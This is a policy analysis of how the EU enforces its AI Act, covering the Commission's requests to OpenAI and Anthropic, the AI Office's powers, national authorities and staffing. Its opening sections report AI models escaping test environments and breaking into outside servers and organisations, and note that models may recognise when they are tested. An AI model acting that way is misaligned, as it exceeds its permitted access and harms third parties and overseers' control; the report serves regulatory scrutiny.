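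According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Rapporteur in November that the questions concerned how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. Rapporteur described this as a request for additional information, which suggests a second letter. But Stanciuc dates questions about the breaches and any EU victims to October, so Rapporteur may have been describing the October letters.

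Both companies replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, citing people familiar with the matter. The Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies and had sent nothing beyond the requests.

### Requests, not proceedings

Press descriptions have often run ahead of the legal steps:

| Date | Description in the press | Step behind it |
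|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The EU is "probing" the wiki takeover (AFP) | OpenAI had filed an incident report |
| 14 October | The EU "is investigating" both companies (Euronews) | The AI Office had sent requests for information |
| 17 October | "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic" (Constantin) | The same requests |
| 6 December | The Commission is preparing formal investigations (Stanciuc) | The Commission was assessing the replies |

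The Commission is investigating in the everyday sense, but it has not opened formal proceedings. That requires a separate decision, which it makes only when it is considering a fine. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has therefore had to answer a formal accusation. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company had broken the law, and the Commission could still close the case without a fine.

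### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Scannell added, in remarks relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI's prototype may therefore not legally be a general-purpose model, however capable it is.

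Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, according to Gori, using the Act's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

The Commission takes the opposite view to Scannell. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this view some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and for cybersecurity protection throughout the model's life. These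 passages would have much less effect if the Act did not cover what happens before release. But recitals are not binding, and a court could read "development" as referring only to risks that training creates and users later face.

Lawyers who have looked only at the duty to report, including Küsters and Herbosch, are divided in the same way.

Officials have not always described the Commission's position in the same way. One told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this account, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. This is the weakest version of the argument, because an agent that breaks into a server is not being supplied to anyone, so an escape hardly counts as placing a model on the market. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat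 an escape as putting an agent into service.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is better because it depends on what the company did or failed to do, which Article 55 regulates, rather than on where the agent ended up.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this probably does not help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company meant to run such a trial.

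The Commission's strongest argument is that at least one of the models involved had already been released. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with its "pre-release" prototype, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before a model's release, so its wording does not cover a company that retests a model it already sells. The Commission would have to show that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time of the test. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the two named models in Anthropic's incidents, it would need to compare the date of each test with the date EU customers first had access to the model.

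OpenAI could reply that most of the damage was done by the prototype, which the company held chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does after the main training run begins as work on the same model. If OpenAI developed the prototype from the same run as a released model, the Commission could therefore argue that the two are legally one model. If the prototype came from a separate run, the Act probably does not cover it, but the Commission can still ask whether OpenAI properly controlled the released model running alongside it.

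### What the Commission could do with its powers

The Commission can demand the test records, the companies' contracts with outside evaluators, and messages showing when managers learned of each incident. It could also compare the risk assessments from before and after July. The Commission could fine a company for a misleading reply without having to prove that the break-ins breached the Act.

The AI Office could test the released models by placing them in a sealed copy of a network and observing whether they try to leave it. This would show how the models behave in the test, though, as with any such test, they may recognise that they are being tested. Officials would still need the companies' records to establish how well OpenAI or Anthropic had sealed their environments in the spring and summer. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The Commission could ask for access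 to it only if the Act treats it as a general-purpose model.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model's supply in the EU, but these break-ins began in the companies' test environments. Taking GPT-5.6 Sol off the EU market would not stop OpenAI from testing its successor in the United States. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also said that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

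The Commission could order such a safeguard under Article 93 only after its own evaluation had raised serious concern about a systemic risk. Binding commitments would be quicker. Both companies have announced tighter control of their test environments, and Anthropic has promised more continuous monitoring of tests and stricter checks on its suppliers. The companies could offer these measures as commitments if they worded them specifically enough for the Office to check compliance.

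**Fine.** For a fine over the break-ins, the Commission would have to prove that:

- the Act covered the model and the test;
- the provider's risk assessment or safeguards fell short of Article 55, judged by what it could have known at the time;
- the provider acted intentionally or negligently;
- the breach was one for which the Commission could impose a fine at the time.

Negligence may be easier to prove against Anthropic, because its models did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet. The company has written that carefully checking internet access before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI had an isolated environment, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI is more vulnerable on supervision, because it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could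 do and later conceded that it needed better monitoring of internal tests.

The duties applied from August 2025, but the incidents in both cases took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission could first impose fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the offence, and the EU's courts have applied this principle to fines on companies. The Commission would therefore do better to look for breaches that continued after that date. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, which makes a continuing failure of containment harder to show.

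A failure to report is a better candidate for a fine. OpenAI had not reported the May RubyGems incident when it became public in September. If the incident was serious enough to require a report, OpenAI's breach of the reporting duty continued well into the period when fines were possible. OpenAI disputes how serious the incident was.

Anthropic's own incidents raise the narrower question of whether it reported them on time. The company identified them on 24 July. The code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so if the incidents counted as such, the first report was due by 29 July. Anthropic informed the Commission before publishing its account on 30 July, but neither has said on which day, or whether the message met the code's requirements for a report.

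### Speed, transparency and dependence on disclosure

The public learned that OpenAI had received a formal request about the break-in 85 days after the company's announcement. When Bloomberg reported on the coming proceedings, 136 days after the announcement, the Commission had not yet decided whether to open them. It had the power to send a binding request for all but the first 12 of those days. The Office spent much of the remaining time studying documents that the companies had volunteered, which it then found insufficient. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing a newer generation of OpenAI's models.

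The Commission has published less about its response than the companies have about the incidents. It has not released its requests or the replies, and it would not say when OpenAI reported the wiki takeover. It has good reason to protect trade secrets and details of security flaws, but it could have published the date of a letter and the legal article it relied on without revealing either. That would have prevented most of the confusion over whether proceedings had begun.

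How the incidents came to light is more troubling for a regulator that depends on reports:

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later identified its models as the source |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Anthropic searched old test records |
| RubyGems | May | Independent researchers published it in September |
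| German-language wiki | Spring | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it in September |

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the company's search, the incidents might have gone unnoticed. According to the Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny, experts on the scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

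If the Commission fines Anthropic for break-ins that only Anthropic's own search uncovered, other developers will have less reason to search their records. The Commission can reduce that risk by prioritising incidents that companies knew about and did not report, and by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

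## Market surveillance of products built on the models

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern their duties as providers of models. The AI Act's separate rules on AI systems treat chatbots and assistants much like other products on sale in the EU. Since Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, the AI Office alone has supervised some of these systems, with stronger powers than it has over models. National authorities supervise most of the others, but many member states were late in naming their authorities.

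### How market surveillance works

Toys and many other products go on sale in the EU without a government permit. The manufacturer checks that the product meets the legal requirements, sometimes with the help of an independent testing body, and declares that it does. Market surveillance authorities check products on the market. An inspector may buy a doll in a shop, have a laboratory test it for toxic chemicals and order the manufacturer to withdraw it if it fails. As the Future of Life Institute explains, the AI Act builds on this system. The authorities therefore have the powers in the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation as well as those in the Act.

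Market surveillance authorities can obtain samples under a cover identity, so an official could open an ordinary account with a chatbot and test it without the provider knowing. According to the European Commission, authorities can also monitor systems remotely and propose joint investigations with the Commission. They must tell the Commission and the other member states about any measure they adopt, because a product unsafe in one country is probably on sale in others.

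A chatbot is harder to check than a physical product such as a doll because its provider can change it overnight for every user. An official who gets an illegal answer one day may be unable to reproduce it the next, and may need the provider's records to prove what happened.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that come from the same corporate group as the model they are built on, and for those that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. A developer therefore cannot shift supervision of its chatbot to a national authority by putting the chatbot in a separate subsidiary.

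The same-group rule has exceptions, mostly for fields with specialised supervisors. National authorities remain responsible for:

- products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, toys and cars;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply or road traffic;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, for banks and insurers only if the system is directly connected with their financial services;
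- systems for the administration of justice, such as software that helps judges to apply the law.

Under Article 75, these exceptions apply only to the same-group rule, so they do not remove a system inside a very large platform from the Office's supervision.

The Office supervises the provider of a system, but usually not the organisations that use it. If a hospital drafts letters to patients with ChatGPT, the Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the hospital.

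For high-risk systems in its remit, the Office also receives the serious-incident reports that would otherwise go to a national authority. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Office is responsible for it but must delegate the work to an approved testing body at the provider's expense. These assessments mainly concern biometric systems, because the same-group rule excludes Annex I products.

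### Requests, inspections and orders to keep data

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and some additional powers. The Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but it can use many of its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

It can ask for information by simple request, which a company may ignore, or by decision, which a company must answer. Model providers received "simple requests" in August 2026 but had to reply to them. The name may come from this article, which had entered into force four weeks earlier.

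The Office can also inspect a company remotely or in person. During an inspection, its officials may:

- enter business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine and copy books, data and other records;
- question managers and staff, and record their answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The Office must inform the national authority before an inspection, but Article 75a does not require it to warn the company. If the company obstructs the officials, the national authority has to help them, with the police if necessary.

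Some countries require a judge's permission to search business premises. The judge must check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious it is. However, the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

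The Office can also order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and keep any data needed to assess compliance. For example, it could order a chatbot's provider to keep conversation logs and earlier versions, so that the provider does not delete evidence when it updates the product.

### Commitments, fines and daily penalties

A company under investigation can offer commitments on any relevant duty, and under Article 75b the Office can make them binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially or if the company supplied incomplete or false information.

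Before the Office concludes that there has been a breach, Article 75c requires it to send preliminary findings and explain which corrective measures it is considering. It must also notify the authority in each affected country before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, but those authorities cannot veto the decision.

The maximum fines come from Article 99, which also applies to national authorities:

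- 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits outright;
- 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, including breaking a binding commitment;
- 1% or €7.5 million for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A start-up with €10 million in sales can therefore be fined at most €300,000 for an ordinary breach involving its chatbot, but up to €15 million for a breach involving its model.

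The Office can also impose periodic penalties until a company obeys, for example by submitting to an inspection or carrying out a corrective order. The limit is awkwardly worded, but the most sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover:

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €2.7 million a day.

After 219 days, the total would reach €600 million, the same as the company's maximum fine for an ordinary breach. Article 75d requires the Office to publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties and to name the companies, while protecting confidential information.

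### How a national authority refers a case

A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system in the AI Office's remit can ask the Office, through its country's single point of contact, to assess the matter, but cannot itself take enforcement action against the provider. The request must name the company and the authority, describe the facts and the rules at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

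The Office must reply within four months of receiving a request, stating whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point, but it has no deadline for finishing the case. The national authority can't force the Office to act.

Article 75a also allows an authority to refer a matter when it only has "reason to suspect" a breach. The article sets no requirements for the request and no deadline for a reply, so an authority that wants an answer should use the more demanding procedure.

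The two levels also have to help each other. National authorities can investigate or inspect on the Office's behalf, under their national law, and lend it experts.

### Powers over models and systems

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections among the AI Office's new powers, but these inspections concern AI systems, not models. The AI Act's enforcement rules for models, Articles 88 to 94, contain no express power to enter premises, and the July amendments did not change those rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) uses "inspect" to mean evaluating a model, not visiting its developer.

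| Power | Over models | Over systems in the Office's remit |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting information | Reply compulsory | Voluntary simple request or binding decision |
| Testing | Evaluation, after consulting the AI Board | Order for access and explanations; covert sampling |
| Inspecting and sealing premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Ordering a company to keep data | No express power | Yes |
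| Binding commitments | On systemic risk only | On any relevant duty |
| Highest possible fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| Periodic penalties | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

The gap is hard to justify by the size of the risks. A provider could face a larger maximum fine for a chatbot that edits photographs to make people appear undressed than for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The gap probably exists because lawmakers could borrow a full set of investigative powers from existing product law but had to write the rules on models from scratch.

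The AI Office might narrow the gap in practice because many model developers also sell a chatbot. Article 75a restricts the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so officials could probably also use documents found while investigating a chatbot as evidence about the model underneath it. But the Office has to state the subject and purpose of each inspection, and a company could challenge one that used the chatbot as a pretext. The Office also cannot inspect premises outside the EU, where the leading American developers do most of their work.

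### A developer's own chatbot

Suppose an American developer offers a chatbot built on its own model, and the Italian version does not tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act has required this disclosure since August 2026. An Italian user complains to the National Cybersecurity Agency, Italy's market surveillance authority. The Agency cannot order the developer to correct the chatbot, so it refers the case to the AI Office with screenshots and an explanation of the suspected breach.

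The Office opens test accounts and confirms the fault. It orders the developer to keep its records and asks, by simple request, when the notice disappeared. If the developer does not answer, the Office can demand the information by decision and impose daily penalties until it replies. The developer could restore the notice and offer a binding commitment to check it after every update.

If the developer sold the same technology as a medical device for diagnosing skin cancer, national authorities would supervise that product instead. The exception for Annex I would apply even though the developer also made the model.

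### A bank's assistant on another company's model

A bank that builds an assistant on a model from an unrelated company is the provider of the assistant, and a national authority supervises the assistant. If the assistant only answers questions about opening hours and card fees, the country's general market surveillance authority normally supervises it. If it assesses whether customers are creditworthy, it is a high-risk system, and the financial supervisor is responsible instead. The main requirements for such systems apply from December 2027.

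Suppose the financial supervisor finds that the assistant gives women lower credit ratings than men with the same finances. The supervisor can examine the bank's data and the instructions the bank gave the model, and order the bank to correct the assistant or stop using it. If the fault seems to lie in the model and the supervisor cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, and only the Office can take the matter up with the model's provider.

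If the bank buys a finished assistant from the model's developer instead of building one, the developer is the provider and comes under the AI Office, but the national supervisor still oversees how the bank uses the assistant.

### Grok inside X

xAI's chatbot Grok runs on the company's own models and is part of X, a very large platform in the same corporate group. The AI Office is responsible for it on both grounds. However, the main EU case over Grok so far has been under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

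In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Commission's investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, almost a year after the images spread.

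The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each of the three variants of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed them all. The European Commission has yet to settle that point. Before fining X, the Commission would have to send the company preliminary findings, give it a chance to reply and consult the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission set out those steps for Meta in a case over scam advertisements.

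The omission also matters for the AI Act. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation makes a platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system inside it. If a platform leaves its chatbot out, officials have no assessment of the chatbot to start from. The AI Office can still investigate, but the preamble allows it to use information from a DSA case only if the company agrees, so it may have to ask X for the same documents again. The authorities must also take each other's fines into account if they punish the same conduct.

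Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. To check those safeguards, testers must try to make a system produce illegal images, which the preamble recognises as legitimate where national law allows it.

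The ban came too late to stop the images that spread last winter, which supports Vergnolle's argument that the EU should first enforce the law it already had. But the ban also covers small apps outside large platforms and applies to every variant of Grok, whatever the Commission decides about X's risk reports. If Grok still produces such images, the Office could bring a case without waiting for the DSA investigation to end.

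### How many national authorities are ready

The latest full count, by the Future of Life Institute on 17 June 2026, was more than ten months after the deadline:

| Status | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and notifying authorities both designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority designated, a bill pending or an announcement made | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
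| Neither designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Countries in the middle group vary widely. Spain had set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, while Portugal had only announced which body would do the work.

Germany's implementing law has since taken effect (on 29 July) and made the Federal Network Agency responsible for market surveillance and complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The draft law also made the agency the notifying authority. If the final law kept that provision, the total rises to ten.

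Denmark's place among the nine is less certain. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not yet named its supervisor, although the institute cites a Danish law that designated three authorities a year earlier. Both may be right if that law covers only the parts of the AI Act that already applied in 2025. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described member states as "actively structuring" their enforcement systems.

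The Act requires authorities to have adequate people, money and technical resources, but there appears to be no count of how many have enough staff. Designating an existing body may add AI to its work without giving it any new experts. Ireland, for example, divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. *KI-MIG*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, welcomed the central role of the Federal Network Agency but called for capable authorities to be built up quickly. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at the AI Board's November meeting, so at least some countries have begun the work.

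A missing authority also weakens supervision by the AI Office, because a country without a contact point cannot make the kind of referral that requires an answer within four months. The same gap limits bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. All 27 member states have named these bodies, but the amended Article 77 requires them to request an AI company's documents through the market surveillance authority. Where there is none, they have to rely on the powers other laws give them.

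The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to designate its authorities. Member states have another year before the main rules on high-risk systems apply, but they already need to enforce the ban on sexual deepfakes and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

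## Staff, budget and independence

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, about half of them in the two units that enforce the AI Act. One deals with regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units together had 71 staff at the end of July 2026, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available in 2027.

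### What the reported numbers count

Press reports in 2026 gave several other figures, which refer to different groups:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | June 2026 | Everyone in the AI Office |
| 71 | Late July 2026 | The compliance and safety units together |
| About 40 | June and September 2026 | The safety unit |
| 36 | Late July 2026 | Probably also the safety unit |
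| 38 additional | Late July 2026 | Probably new posts for supervising AI systems |

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. In June, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The New York Times put the unit at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen's answer is official and the later count roughly agrees with it, so 40 is the better figure. The 36 may be an older count or leave out support staff.

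The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies" (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The same number appears in the European Commission's November 2025 financial statement for the Digital Omnibus. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts to supervise AI systems and run a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test products before release. It planned to fill 15 posts with existing staff and 38 with new recruits.

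If the AP's figure comes from that plan, the 38 people are mainly for the Office's new work on chatbots and other systems. The Commission wrote in the same statement that its existing staff were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", which then covered mostly models. It expected the two kinds of work to support each other, since an official who has tested a model already knows a lot about the chatbot built on it. Many of the 38 had probably not started work by July, because the Commission was still advertising contract posts in both units. The 40 or so posts expected in 2027 may be largely the same ones.

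### Why hiring has been slow

In May 2024 the Commission planned for an Office of 140 people (Eunews, 2024), and it took about two years to reach that size. The Office also seems to have missed a later target. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, well above the figure Virkkunen gave the following June.

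Pay is one obstacle to recruiting technical staff. Advertised salaries were equivalent to $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's pay scales leave little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

The pool of candidates is also small. Staff generally have to be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer there was probably no fixed rule on balancing nationalities but an "implicit political desire" to do so. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

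The Office has attracted some strong specialists. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025. Outside contractors who help with testing supply some of the missing expertise, but the Office needs its own experts to judge their work.

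### The vacant leadership posts

Two of the most important technical posts were empty while independent experts drafted the code of practice under the Office's supervision. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, about a year and a half after the Office was set up. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

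The search for a lead scientific adviser took longer. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that applications closed in December 2024, and that by the following May the Commission had received dozens but had not appointed anyone. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued against choosing an existing Commission official. They thought that few officials would have the credentials, and that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified one in the post.

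The Commission chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, whose appointment was public by late July 2026. Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at the University of Oxford and studies how to check and steer systems whose behaviour involves chance, such as autonomous vehicles. The adviser supports the Office's scientific assessment of models, but also its work on AI innovation.

### Budget and the resources clause

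In early 2024, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and other countries asked how the Commission would pay for the Office. The Commission replied that the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 contained no additional funds, according to minutes reported by Euronews. It planned to bring in 80 people from outside the Commission and transfer 20 from within it. The Office's initial budget was €46.5 million, according to the Center for Future Generations, a think tank cited by Transformer.

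The European Commission budgeted €4.1 million for 2026 and €7.7 million for 2027 to pay for the 53 posts in the Digital Omnibus plan. Only five of the posts were for officials or temporary staff on the Commission's regular payroll. Another 43 were for contract staff, and the other five were for experts on loan from member states. The Commission allowed about €101,000 a year for each contract worker and loaned expert.

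In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to Article 64 of the AI Act, under which the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the Act. The preamble to the final law also calls for enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise".

The new paragraph, Article 64(3), sets no minimum number of staff and no deadline. It applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Parliament and the member states still set the funding each year. A court could hardly order them to fund a particular number of posts under this clause. The clause is more useful as an argument in budget negotiations, especially over the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The Office will face competition in those negotiations, because EU bodies want 2,500 more staff in computing, IT security and AI, according to heise online's *Commission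 calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

### How many people would be enough

Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites this figure without the calculation behind it, so it is better treated as an informed judgement than a measured need. If the Commission fills all 40 posts expected in 2027 and nobody leaves, the compliance and safety units will have about 111 people and would need 49 more by 2030. The gap is wider if most of the new recruits work on AI systems, because Pour Demain's figure covers only work on models.

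The chairs who wrote the code's safety chapter expected at most 15 companies to have models with systemic risk. With 15 companies, a staff of 71 would provide fewer than five officials per company, and a staff of 160 more than ten. Five people can read a company's reports and question its staff, but they would have trouble also running their own tests, preparing a case that might end in court, and overseeing the many providers of less advanced models.

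In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 people to implement the AI Act in 2025. At the time, the AI Office had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on the Act. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people for the safety unit alone, two and a half times its present size.

The UK's AI Security Institute has consistently had more staff than the Office. It had more than 150 when the Office had 85, and about 250 in August 2025, roughly twice as many as the Office. The totals understate the difference in testing capacity, because the Office's figure includes people who promote AI or coordinate policy. About 90 of the institute's staff were technical. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pays more than the usual civil-service rates. It also started with £100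 million, more than twice the Office's initial budget. But it has no law to enforce, so it needs fewer people to draft decisions and defend them in court.

The Commission's Digital Services Act team is a closer comparison because it investigates and fines companies. *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) gives a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025, most likely for this team. The AI Office was then aiming for about 160 in total, including staff who do not work on enforcement. Christoph also notes that the Digital Services Act team could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

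That team also has steadier funding. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge the largest platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The Commission's plan for the new AI posts included no contribution from companies, so the AI Office has to compete with other EU spending for the money to fund every post.

### Regulator and promoter

The Office has to enforce the AI Act and also help the European AI industry grow. The original plan gave it separate units for AI and robotics research, socially useful applications such as cancer diagnosis, and the EU's AI strategy. Virkkunen is responsible for both enforcement and the EU's effort to catch up with the United States and China.

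The Commission planned to pay most of the new supervisory staff from the Digital Europe Programme, and justified this by the programme's aim of "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe". For 2027, it intended to take the money from the programme's AI budget, so each extra supervisor would leave a little less for supporting European AI companies.

The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. The 27 commissioners normally make major decisions together, so the trade commissioner has a say in whether to fine an American developer. The EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of governments, but nothing prevents them from weighing one Commission policy against another. The AI Act is stricter with national authorities, which must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

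### A separate agency or the Commission

A separate agency could decide cases without having to consider tariffs or investment. Outsiders would have less reason to suspect a political bargain when it dropped a case, or a move in a trade dispute when it fined an American company. One precedent is the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency that directly supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them.

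The usual arguments for central enforcement, such as consistency and pooled expertise, do not answer this, because they apply equally to an EU agency.

The better arguments for keeping enforcement in the Commission are practical. Moving it to an agency would require new legislation, because the AI Act gives the powers over models exclusively to the Commission. The AI Office would also lose time and probably staff during the move. The agency would normally recruit under the same EU staff rules, so it would have much the same trouble hiring because of pay and citizenship requirements. Member states usually sit on the boards of EU agencies, which gives them another way to apply political pressure.

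Splitting enforcement would also make some cases harder. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so its DSA team and the AI Office now both examine OpenAI's product. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the main remaining gap institutional and wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. That would be harder if the teams belonged to different organisations.

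On balance, a new agency makes little sense while the safety unit has only 40 people. The Commission could reduce the conflict of interest sooner by moving the enforcement units away from the units that promote AI. It would not have to wait for a new law, because it created the Office by its own decision.

### Whether political pressure has changed decisions

There is good evidence that politics has affected the AI Act as a whole. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Uuk's summary of the article mentions no request,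 test or fine that the Commission dropped for political reasons.

The clearest example of trade policy affecting an enforcement decision comes from competition law. In September 2025, the Commission held back a fine on Google's advertising business after the trade commissioner objected, according to press reports at the time. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days, so the objection seems to have delayed the fine but not prevented it.

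The Commission does not appear to be avoiding American companies under the AI Act so far. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, and later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Recent EU fines on American technology companies had already irritated President Trump, according to McNeil. Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

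Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, nevertheless complained after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He blamed working methods unsuited to such a fast-moving technology, not American pressure. Outsiders cannot easily tell these causes apart, because a case that stalls for lack of staff looks the same as one that commissioners have quietly delayed. The size of the Office is also a political choice, and keeping it small would limit enforcement without anyone intervening in a particular case.

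## Evaluating bodies in other countries

The AI Office may be short of staff, but the Commission can order a company to open a model to it. Most bodies that do similar work outside the EU have no such order behind them. They differ in what gives them access to a model, whether they see it before release, whether they can compel a company to cooperate, whether they can keep a model off the market, and what they publish:

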